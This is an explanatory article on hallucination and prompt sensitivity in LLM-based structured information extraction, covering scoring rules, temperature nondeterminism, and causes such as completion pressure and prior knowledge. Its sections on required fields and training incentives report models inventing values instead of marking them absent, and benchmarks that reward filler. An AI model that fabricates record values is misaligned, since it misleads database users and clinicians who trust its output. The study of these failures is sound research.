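# Hallucination and prompt sensitivity in structured information extraction with large language models

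## Extracting structured records with a prompted language model

Structured extraction is the task of filling a fixed set of fields from a text, so that a reader can trace each value back to that text. Hospitals use it to turn clinical notes into database rows, and companies use it on contracts, filings and reports. The schema lists the fields and gives the type and allowed values of each. It is now common to give a large language model (LLM) the text, the schema and a written instruction. Two recurring failures are that the model returns values the text does not contain, and that it returns a different record when someone rewords the instruction.

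The classic tasks of information extraction predate language models and still shape the field. *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three of them with the sentence "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Named entity recognition finds the names and sorts them by type, so Steve Jobs is a person and Apple is an organisation. Relation extraction links the two as (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple). Event extraction finds the word that marks an event, here "returned", and fills the event's roles, such as employee and employer. Each task used to need its own trained model, but a language model can handle all three because only the requested output changes.

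A schema can also cover a whole document. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) contains 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, résumés and US company filings, with the correct values filled in by human annotators. Its schemas range from 12 to 369 fields. The standard for a correct answer varies by field. An agreement number must match exactly, while "ABC Corp" is accepted for "ABC Corporation".

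A small made-up example will serve throughout. An emergency doctor writes: "Woman, 71, chest pain, troponin normal, started on aspirin, discharged home". (Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage.) The schema has five fields: age, smoker (yes / no / not documented), drug, dose and follow-up date. The note contains an age and a drug. It contains nothing about smoking, no dose and no date, so those three are absent fields, for which the right answer is "not documented" or null, the JSON marker for an empty value. Two prompts that ask for the same thing return these records:

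| Field | Correct value | First prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Smoker | not documented | no | not documented |
| Drug | aspirin | aspirin | aspirin |
| Dose | null | 81 mg | null |
| Follow-up date | null | null | null |

Real schemas look much like this. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) ran three differently worded prompts over hospital discharge summaries to fill 17 fields, each with yes, no or "not documented". Murin separated "no" from "not documented" because an explicit "no" means a clinician considered the feature and ruled it out. A count of non-smokers that uses the first record above will include a woman whose smoking history nobody wrote down.

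### One call, step by step

The prompt in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) has a typical five-part layout: a description of the application, a short task explanation, the schema, a simple example of the output format, and the paragraphs to process. The output format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named values that most software can read. Some prompts give only an empty JSON template. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) replaces the template with a full JSON Schema, which sets the name, type and constraints of every field. For the smoker field, a schema can list the three permitted answers, which an empty template omits.

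The model then generates the record one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Xu and colleagues write the probability of a whole record as

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

where $X$ is the document, $P$ the prompt, $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ the tokens of the record, $y_{<i}$ the tokens generated so far, and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Nothing in this formula restricts a dose to strings that occur in $X$. The model can output "81 mg" whenever those tokens are probable enough, and what makes them probable is a matter of training as well as of the note. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so once "aspirin" stands in the drug field it influences what follows in the dose field.

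A setting called temperature controls how the software uses these probabilities to pick a token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

The model returns text, which ordinary code must turn into a record. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026), a tutorial on mental health notes, describes the usual steps. The code parses the reply by locating the JSON and reading out its fields, then checks the result against the schema. It then normalises small differences of form, such as "YES" for "yes", and flags whatever it cannot read. Normalising must not change the meaning. Saha and Edgcomb warn against shortening "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", for example, because they are distinct diagnoses.

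Developers can get parseable output in several ways. *CienaLLM* (2025), a system that extracts climate impacts from news articles, compares written format instructions with tool calling, in which the developer registers the schema as a function that the model can invoke. It also compares a single model call with two calls, where the first produces a free-text answer and the second converts it to JSON. Two calls take longer but often give more reliable formatting. Constrained decoding enforces the format during generation by blocking every token that would break it.

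All of this concerns the form of the output. Murin's pipeline, for instance, checks that types match the schema and that each value belongs to its permitted set. The faulty record in the example would pass because "no" is a permitted answer for smoker and "81 mg" is a well-formed dose. Ferguson and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families and found that, in one of their five document types, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON but only 12.5% of the fields passed the check on content.

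### Precision, recall and F1

Three scores recur in nearly every evaluation. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct. Recall is the share of the values in the text that the model returned correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If null and "not documented" count as returning no value, the model returned four values in the first record in the table (71, no, aspirin, 81 mg). Two of them are correct, so precision is 0.5. The note supports two values and the model returned both, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The record from the reworded prompt scores 1 on all three measures.

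Invented values therefore lower precision but not recall, so the two prompts would look equal in a paper that reports only recall. Omissions, where the model fails to return a value stated in the text, lower recall but not precision. A wrong value in place of a right one lowers both. Which score deserves more weight depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Saha and Edgcomb prioritized recall when screening notes for self-harm, because a missed case is dangerous, and precision when looking for patients who had stopped their antipsychotic medication, to spare clinicians needless follow-up.

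Scores also depend on how the scorer treats empty fields. A scorer that counts "not documented" and null as ordinary answers would give the first record three out of five and the second five out of five. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both treat empty fields the same way, and many papers do not make their rule easy to find.

### Unsupported by the text, or false about the world

"Hallucination" has meant different things in different parts of the field. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the term to any span of a summary that the source document does not support, except paraphrases and sound inferences. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, while extrinsic ones add material from elsewhere. A hallucination can therefore be true under this definition. For example, one of their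 systems summarised a BBC article about the London mayoral election and correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not contain.

Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions where they improved a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledged that they could do so. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that the annotators found in the output of systems of the time were wrong.

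The meaning of "hallucination" has since widened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift from output unsupported by a source to output that is false. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey, uses the word for content that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world or cannot be checked against them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input or contradict themselves.

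The standard for extraction is faithfulness to the input. Low-dose aspirin tablets in the United States usually contain 81 mg, so the woman in the example may well have received that dose. The value is still invented, because the note does not support it. The leniency allowed in summarisation makes little sense here, because readers of the database will assume the doctor recorded "81 mg". A faithful record also preserves errors in the note. If the doctor had mistyped the age as 17, the record should contain 17, and catching the error would be a separate task.

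Under Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, an evaluation must name its reference world (what counts as true) and a rule for conflicts between sources. It can then label each claim in an output true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. A field in an extracted record is better read as a claim about the note than about the patient. Nobody can tell from the note whether the patient took 81 mg, so a claim that she did would be unknown and would not count as a hallucination. But "the note gives a dose of 81 mg" is false, and so is "the note records that she does not smoke".

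### Two meanings of "prompt tuning"

The call described above does not change the model's weights. A developer adapts the model by rewriting the instruction and adding examples, and many practitioners call the result a prompt-tuned model. In research papers, "prompt tuning" usually refers to a different technique, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced under that name in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

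A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table, so writing a prompt is in effect choosing vectors from that table. Lester and colleagues instead placed a short run of free vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input and trained them by gradient descent on labelled examples to make the correct outputs more probable. In their notation, the output probability changes from $\Pr_\theta(Y \mid [P; X])$ to $\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$, and training updates only the prompt's parameters, $\theta_P$. For the largest model they used, T5-XXL with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. At that model size, soft prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Written prompts did far worse in that generation of models. GPT-3, with worked examples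 in its prompt, scored 71.8, compared with 89.3 for a retrained T5-XXL.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes the same distinction as "tuning-free prompting" versus "fixed-LM prompt tuning", and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) distinguishes hard from soft prompts. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still uses "prompt tuning" in the research sense, for trained vectors. The two techniques need to be kept separate here because a soft prompt has no wording to rephrase and needs labelled data, which people who write prompts often lack. From here on, "prompt-tuned" means adapted through a written prompt with the weights unchanged, unless soft prompts are named.

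Few-shot examples are solved input-output pairs placed in a written prompt, such as two other notes with their correct records. A zero-shot prompt has none. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a comparison on medical reports, used three randomly chosen examples in its few-shot condition.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights by continuing its training on labelled pairs, which for extraction are texts with their correct records. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of SFT that needs less computation and memory because it freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) groups LoRA with soft prompts because both save computing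 power and memory, but a LoRA adapter acts inside the model's layers, while a soft prompt acts only on its input.

### Prompt sensitivity, and why temperature zero does not remove it

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs or scores change when the prompt varies but the input and model stay the same. Prompts may differ in layout as well as wording. The prompts tested on heart-imaging reports in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) included two that differed only in the structure of the JSON template. GPT-OSS was the most robust to this change, while Mistral was very sensitive to it.

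Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, turns the idea into a number. Choi runs one model on the same test items under $K$ paraphrased instructions $I_1, \dots, I_K$, computes the performance score $M(\theta, I_k)$ for each, and takes the standard deviation:

$$S(\theta) = \operatorname{Std}_{k}\, M(\theta, I_k)$$

A low $S$ means that the score barely depends on the prompt's wording, but the extracted records may still vary. If one prompt produces an invented dose in the first of two notes and another prompt produces one in the second, both get the same score and $S$ is zero, although their outputs differ on both notes. Equal scores can hide more disagreement in a record with dozens of fields than in Choi's tasks, which were search relevance judgments with a single label per item. Murin compares the records themselves, field by field, which detects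 such disagreements without correct answers but cannot show which prompt is right.

Setting the temperature to zero is a popular remedy for unstable output, but it only removes the random draw from the token probabilities. The probabilities still depend on $P$, as the formula for generation shows, so a reworded prompt can make a different token the most probable. If "no" is slightly more probable than "not documented" under one wording and slightly less probable under another, the answer changes even without random sampling. Murin ran every prompt at temperature zero, and with the full-size GPT-5.4 model, a change of wording still changed the extracted main reason for admission in roughly one summary in eight.

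Setting the temperature to zero also does not always make a single prompt's output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Saha and Edgcomb's statement that temperature zero ensures identical outputs across runs is therefore not true in general.

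Repeated runs of the same prompt can differ because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and tiny differences in the sums can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the model ran more slowly. Saha and Edgcomb processed their notes one at a time on a local machine, where the load does not vary, which probably explains why their repeated runs agreed. On a shared server, anyone measuring prompt sensitivity should first run one prompt several times to see how much the outputs differ, because only disagreement beyond that level can be attributed to the wording.

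## Why models fill fields that the text leaves empty

The faulty record in the aspirin example contains two invented values, a dose of 81 mg and a "no" for smoker. Several causes can produce such values, and more than one can affect the same field. Lamba and colleagues trace hallucinations to the training data, the training process and generation. They mention that GPT-3 turned incomplete clinical prompts into fluent but fabricated prescriptions. Experiments support some of the proposed causes, while others are so far only plausible.

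### Completion pressure

Once the model has generated the key "dose", the next token has to begin a value. In ordinary data files, that key usually precedes an actual dose, so a dose is a likely continuation whatever the note contains. We call this pull towards a value completion pressure.

Some made-up probabilities show how it can work. Suppose that after the key the model gives 0.6 to a quotation mark, which opens a string, and 0.4 to null. Once the string is open, suppose it gives 0.5 to "81 mg", 0.3 to "not documented" and 0.2 to "325 mg" (treating each as a single step for simplicity). The complete values then have these probabilities:

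| Value in the dose field | Probability |
|---|---|
| null | 0.40 |
| "81 mg" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| "not documented" | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| "325 mg" | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

The two empty answers have a combined probability of 0.58, so the model gives more probability to a blank than to a dose. But at temperature zero the software picks the quotation mark, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then the most likely string, "81 mg". Ordinary generation does not go back and change the quotation mark.

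In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether the form itself causes models to invent content. Usman gave 13 models social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text, then asked how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials. When filling in a JSON form whose fields were all required and could not be left blank, it invented one every time. Since the post and the question stayed the same, the format must have caused the change.

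In a third condition, the form accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, and GPT-5.5 never invented anything, so a key alone was not enough to make this model fill the field. Smaller models were less consistent. Between prose and the form that allowed blanks, the rate of invented reactions rose from 65% to 92% for Gemma 4 e4B and from 82% to 100% for Mistral 7B, but fell from 88% to 60% for Gemma 4 26B. All nine open-weight models invented a reaction in at least 65% of their prose answers, which pressure to complete a form cannot explain.

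Models are most likely to invent a value when a required field has a closed list with no option for missing information. Usman's second set of inputs consisted of customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. With all fields required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a closed list. It chose "frustrated" for a ticket marked high priority with three earlier contacts. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available". The model would be just as likely to invent a value for the smoker field in the example if its list lacked "not documented".

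Usman built these inputs so that the answer was always missing, which makes scoring easy but doesn't show how often models behave the same way on real documents. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) offers some evidence from real documents. Models with 0.6 to 3 billion weights had a recall of 0.93 to 1.00 but a precision of only 0.15 to 0.43, as one would expect if they filled nearly every field. The paper also points to two fields on annual water flow that were consistently missing from the documents, and on which every model had an F1 of zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no model can return a correct value for a field that has none, and some scorers also give zero to a model that leaves such a field empty.

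### Prior knowledge competes with the text

Completion pressure explains why the model returns some dose, but not why it returns 81 mg. "Aspirin" and "81 mg" often occur together in American medical text, and the model learned this association during training. A dose stated in the note, such as 75 mg, could have outweighed the association, but the note gives none. The "no" for smoker may have a similar origin, since most adults do not smoke.

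Relation extraction is a good place to test this, because an experimenter can change the names in a sentence and leave the rest alone. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, give the example "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99." Asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in this sentence, GPT-3.5 answered "founder". For their main test they put pairs of names into sentences that expressed a different relation from the original one, and measured the memorization ratio. If $P_o$ stands for the chance of getting the original relation back and $P_s$ for the chance of getting the one in the new sentence, the ratio is

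$$MR = \frac{P_o}{P_o + P_s}$$

A model that read only the sentence would score zero.

They then replaced the names with placeholders and told the model that the first could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the second any of three technology companies. This lowered the ratio by up to 17.6 points compared with the best alternative prompt. Placeholders without such a description reduced the ratio to zero, but also lowered F1 from 71.8 to 37.9. The names were therefore misleading the model, but they also gave it information it needed about what kinds of things the sentence was about.

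In these sentences the text contradicts the model's prior knowledge, whereas for an absent field the text provides no information. The closest experiment is in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023), which removed all the text around the names in TACRED, a standard test set. The model still returned the correct relation for many items. These answers are invented, because no remaining text supports them, but an ordinary scorer would mark them correct. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) shows the same dependence on names in whole documents. A model trained on factual texts extracted a relation from the original document but missed it after the names were changed.

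*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, along with five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It first identified the answers each model gave consistently when a question was reworded. It then supplied passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly, or contradicted them absurdly (one passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party). Contradiction had little effect when the task was to copy out the sentence containing the answer. When the answer needed some paraphrase or inference, every model did worse on contradictory passages, even though it was instructed to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones.

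This suggests that fields a model can copy from the text, such as a drug name or a stated dose, are safer than fields that need judgment, where prior knowledge has more opportunity to interfere. A smoker field often needs judgment, for instance when the note records only that the patient "gave up in 1998". The comparison is slightly imperfect, though, because Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the inference task and free text for the copying task.

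Long documents may make the problem worse. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when text and prior knowledge conflict, models rely on prior knowledge more often as the input gets longer. In this respect, a hundred-page contract is a harder case than a one-line emergency note.

Prior knowledge also affects how convincing the invented values are. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) studied imputation, where the goal is to estimate the missing cells of a table. Models did better on public datasets than on private or specialised ones, which the paper attributes to knowledge from pretraining. If the same holds in extraction, invented values in familiar domains will more often be factually correct even though the text does not state them, and a reviewer who checks only for plausibility will miss them.

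### Identifiers that look valid

Suppose the schema had a sixth field for the drug's code in a medical vocabulary. The note contains "aspirin" but no code, so the model has to generate one from its weights, token by token. The format is easy to learn because all codes share it. The digits are arbitrary, so the model can produce the right ones only if it learned aspirin's exact code in training. Otherwise it generates a string in the right format, which may belong to another concept or to none.

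Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms for human traits and symptoms and 4,023 terms for parts of cells. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the first set and 17.8% of the second, and Llama's accuracy was within about one percentage point of that on both sets. Among the strongest predictors of success was how often people had used a term to annotate diseases or proteins. The models gave the right code for fewer than one in 200 of the terms that nobody had used in this way. A term's length and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little.

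These are correlations, but they fit the explanation well, since the cell terms also have far more annotations on average (209 versus 14). Completion pressure probably contributed too, because the prompt told the models to return only the code and gave them no obvious way to decline. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) found earlier that models give the same wrong code for many different concepts, as one would expect if they substitute frequent codes for rare ones.

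Each code in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, ends in a checksum digit, calculated from the other digits, that helps test whether the code is valid. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found that this digit was wrong in over 99% of the malformed codes in most of their settings.

### Values copied from the prompt

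The model generates the record from both the prompt $P$ and the document $X$, which it receives as a single sequence of tokens. When the note gives no dose, the model may therefore copy one from the prompt, an error called leakage from examples. The copied value could come from a few-shot example with "81 mg" in its dose field, or from a field description such as "the dose, e.g. 81 mg".

The evidence for this is indirect. Sun and colleagues cite work by Kortukov and colleagues on real documents, in which a model was more likely to keep giving a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the input, even as a distractor. An example containing "81 mg" would have this effect on a model already likely to answer "81 mg". In their own experiments, Sun and colleagues repeated a passage several times and found that the remaining mistakes tended towards the answers that occurred most often in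 the input. Both results come from question answering, so applying them to few-shot extraction is an inference.

Developers can easily test whether values from the example in their prompt leak into other records. If the example note and its record both give aspirin at an odd dose, say 83 mg, then any 83 mg in the output for other notes must have come from the example. With 81 mg, a common dose, developers couldn't tell whether the model had copied the example or drawn on prior knowledge.

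### Damaged input

Some errors arise before the model receives the text. If the note is a scan, character recognition software may misread "75 mg" as "15 mg". If the document is long, a retrieval step that selects passages for the prompt may include one about a different patient. The model can then return a value that its input fully supports but that is wrong about the document. Such a value is not invented under the definition used here, and changing the model or the instruction will not fix it. An evaluator can distinguish these errors from invented values by running the same prompt on a clean transcription.

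Damage to a document can also create absent fields. If the recognition software drops the line with the dose, the model faces the same pressures to fill the gap as in the running example. Marking the gap would probably help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can identify what was removed from a text. The models did poorly, but much better when a placeholder replaced the missing words. The paper hypothesizes that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, represents absence poorly because a gap has no tokens to attend to. Finding deletions is a different task from filling a schema, but a recognition step that writes "[illegible]" at least gives the model tokens to attend to.

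### Does training reward guessing?

Another possible cause, which lies outside any single call, is that training and evaluation have rewarded models for filling blanks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. Its first premise is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ points on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero. The second premise is that developers train and select models to do well on such tests. The argument also requires that the habit of guessing carries over to ordinary use.

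The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a mistake costs $c$ points, guessing earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

Extraction only partly fits the first premise. In a quiz the answer exists and the model may not know it, whereas for an absent field "not documented" is the right answer, and many scorers give credit for it. F1 also penalises invented values, but a guess can still raise it. F1 equals $2C/(R+G)$, where $C$ is the number of correct values, $R$ the number returned and $G$ the number in the text. Returning one more value, with probability $p$ of being correct, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever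 $p$ exceeds half the current F1. For a system with an F1 of 0.8, a guess with a 45% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score.

Some evaluations explicitly require filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured output from images, has a prompt with rules for completing required fields whose values the model cannot find. Unless the schema names a default, the model must enter the first permitted value for a closed list and a row of hash signs for a string. It may enter null only where the schema permits it. Under these rules, a model would record the woman in the example as a smoker if the smoker field were required and its list began with "yes". The hash signs are easy to filter out, but nobody can distinguish that "yes" from a real one. The prompt shows that a benchmark can treat a filled field as good behaviour, but not that any developer has trained a model this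 way.

Usman's results count against a simple version of the argument. GPT-5.5 abstained in nearly all its prose answers, so its training rewards did not produce a general habit of guessing. Three Claude models from one developer also behaved very differently when the form allowed no blank. Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction in 90% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 13%, while Haiku 4.5 refused every time. Usman suggests a narrower cause, that developers train models to treat the format as a hard constraint and abstention as a preference, so the models follow the format when the two conflict. This explanation fits the data, but Usman did not train any models to test it.

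### Signals inside the model

If invented values arise when prior knowledge overrides the input, the model's internal activity might reveal it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for such signals in questions about films. Llama-2-7B received up to 20 facts written as short triples, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and always had the answer among them. One of their two measures, the semantic alignment score, compares the model's internal vector at each answer token, $h_t$, with a vector $g_i$ for each relevant fact:

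$$SAS = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \cos(h_t, g_i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of answer tokens, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. A low score means the answer's internal representation resembles none of the supplied facts. The second measure is how strongly attention concentrates on the facts that link the question directly to the answer.

Wrong answers had lower alignment on average, but across 5,000 questions the correlation between alignment and correctness was only 0.15. Attention was slightly more concentrated in wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.05 between concentration and correctness. The two measures predicted errors better together. When attention was broad, 5.0% of answers with high alignment were wrong, compared with 22.2% of those with low alignment. A classifier trained on both measures reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and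 1 is perfect, while the best of six existing methods reached 0.69. The measures were much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on questions about tables, where error rates were between 81% and 88% for all four combinations of high and low scores.

This method would be hard to apply to clinical notes. The inputs were lists of triples or table cells, not prose, and the main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues also identified the relevant facts by tracing a path from the question to the known correct answer, which a hospital filling in a new record does not have. An absent field has no such path, so the scores as defined cannot be computed for the dose in the example. A version for extraction would have to compare the returned value with every passage in the note and treat a poor match with all of them as a warning. It would also need access to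 the model's internal vectors, which commercial services generally do not provide.

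## Measuring invented values

Nearly every published hallucination rate comes from comparing the finished record with something outside the model, because few users can see the model's internal vectors. The reference may be the source text, a list of valid codes, a record filled in by a human, or the knowledge that the input never contained the answer. These comparisons count different things, so the same output can score 7% on one and 15% on another.

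### Sorting the errors

Suppose the note in the running example also mentioned that the woman takes metoprolol, a heart drug, at 50 mg. The model could then go wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | What the note gives | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | no dose for aspirin | 81 mg |
| Omission | "started on aspirin" | null in the drug field |
| Misplaced value | 50 mg for metoprolol, no dose for aspirin | 50 mg as the dose of aspirin |
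| Misreading | age 71 | 77 |

Ferguson and colleagues count invented values separately from omissions, because an invented value adds false information to a database while an omission loses true information. They label each field present if it holds a value, null if the record explicitly marks it as empty, and missing if the record leaves out the key. They score a hallucination when the human record has null and the model returns a value, and an omission when the human record has a value and the model's output lacks the key.

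A null value and a missing key can have different causes. If a note names a drug, a null in the drug field amounts to a false claim that it doesn't, whereas a missing key may only mean that the output broke off early. Some scorers ignore this difference. A second, unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing key as null, so a model gets credit for skipping a field that is absent from the source.

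The categories in the table overlap. Nothing in the note supports 50 mg as the dose of aspirin, so this misplaced value is also invented. It still needs its own label, because a search of the note for "50 mg" will find a match and not reveal the error. A misread age of 77 occurs nowhere in the note, so it looks just like an invented value. From here on, a wrong value counts as invented if it fills an absent field, or if it replaces a stated value and occurs nowhere in the text.

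Sorting a system's errors can change how we judge it. For *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 4,383 experiments from 1,124 sources on cold spraying, which builds up metal parts by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. OpenAI's o4-mini first extracted the data, and people then relabelled the articles most likely to contain errors. To estimate the error rate on the rest, Price and colleagues hand-labelled 20 randomly chosen articles, which contained 80 experiments. The model had extracted 77 experiments from these articles, and 69 matched the hand labels, for a precision of 89.6% and a recall of 86.3%.

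When Price and colleagues checked the eight unmatched records against the articles, many turned out to be real measurements, so the hallucination rate was lower than the 10% or so that eight records would suggest. One article reported strength and hardness for six experiments, and the model returned twelve records, with strength and hardness in separate ones. From another article, it extracted two strength values that summarised someone else's paper, which the instructions excluded. If six of the twelve split records matched, these two articles account for all eight unmatched records.

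Such errors matter because a split record no longer links a material's strength to its hardness, but telling the model not to guess would not fix them. The sample is also small and excludes every article that the automatic checks flagged, for instance for broken output or implausible values. Invented numbers could be more common in those articles.

### One output, several rates

A hypothetical example shows how far the rates can diverge. A model has 400 fields to fill from a batch of notes, and the notes give no value for 120 of them. The model fills 18 of those 120 anyway, omits 10 values that the notes state, and gets 14 stated values wrong. Six of the 14 wrong values appear nowhere in the notes. The model copied five of the 18 values from elsewhere in the notes.

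| | Left empty | Correct value | Wrong value that occurs in the text | Wrong value that occurs nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text states a value (280) | 10 | 256 | 8 | 6 |
| Absent field (120) | 102 | – | 5 | 13 |

The model returned 288 values, of which 256 are correct. Precision is 88.9%, recall is 91.4% and F1 is 90.1%, which many papers would report as a good result. Two other rates describe the inventions directly:

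$$\text{fill rate} = \frac{\text{absent fields filled}}{\text{absent fields}} = \frac{18}{120} = 15\%$$

$$\text{invented share} = \frac{\text{invented values}}{\text{returned values}} = \frac{18 + 6}{288} = 8.3\%$$

An evaluator who searches the notes for each returned value would flag only the 19 in the last column, or 6.6%, because the five copied values do occur in the text. A stricter evaluator might call all 32 wrong values unsupported, which gives 11.1%. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of research on growing crops together, defines hallucination as a filled cell whose counterpart in the human table is empty. Its "factual rate" is the share of filled cells that have a filled counterpart, here 270 of 288. The remaining 6.3% are hallucinations, while the six values that replaced a stated one count as "incorrectness". The hallucination rate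 for this one output could therefore be 6.3%, 6.6%, 8.3%, 11.1% or 15%, depending on the definition.

The invented share also depends on the schema. If the same model processed notes with 280 stated values and only 20 absent fields, and still filled 15% of the absent fields, it would fill three. Its invented share would fall to 9 of 273, or 3.3%, although its behaviour had not changed. The fill rate is therefore better for comparing models or prompts, while the invented share is more useful for judging how far to trust a value in the database. Both measures need a reasonable number of cases. With 18 of 120 absent fields filled, a 95% confidence interval for the fill rate runs from about 10% to 22%, even if we generously assume that the fields are independent.

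F1 can hide invented values completely if the scorer counts correct nulls as correct answers. The model in the example then has 358 correct answers out of 400, or 89.5%. A model that invented nothing but omitted 42 stated values would get the same score.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few benchmarks with models from late 2026. It tests coding agents, which can write and run programs while they extract, on 100 difficult synthetic documents. The agent with Claude Opus 5.5 got every value right in 61 documents and the one with GPT-6 Astra in 59. However, the benchmark combines nulls and other values in a single F1 score, so the published scores do not show how many of the remaining errors were inventions.

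### Inferences, units and names

Calculating any of these rates requires deciding whether the text supports each value. This is often obvious, but three kinds of value are hard to judge.

Some values follow from the text without appearing in it. If a note gives a date of birth and a date of admission, subtracting one from the other gives the patient's age at admission, which few people would call invented. If a note mentions aspirin without a dose, filling in "81 mg" requires an assumption about what doctors usually prescribe. A workable rule is to accept a value only if it follows from the text and the rules stated in the schema, without any other fact about the world.

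A schema can also require outside knowledge by design. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on images of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Doctors there usually write only a drug's brand name, but the schema also requires the active ingredient, which the model must supply from memory. The benchmark counts an ingredient as fabricated only if it is wrong. Its answer key lists acceptable alternatives for each ingredient, such as another salt of the same substance, but never a different drug of the same class.

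This is a sensible way to score the field, although it changes what the total means. The most serious of the three fabrication tiers combines invented drugs with wrong ingredients for real drugs, and wrong ingredients are more common. Both errors should concern a pharmacist, but only invented drugs show a model adding something that the schema did not prompt it to add.

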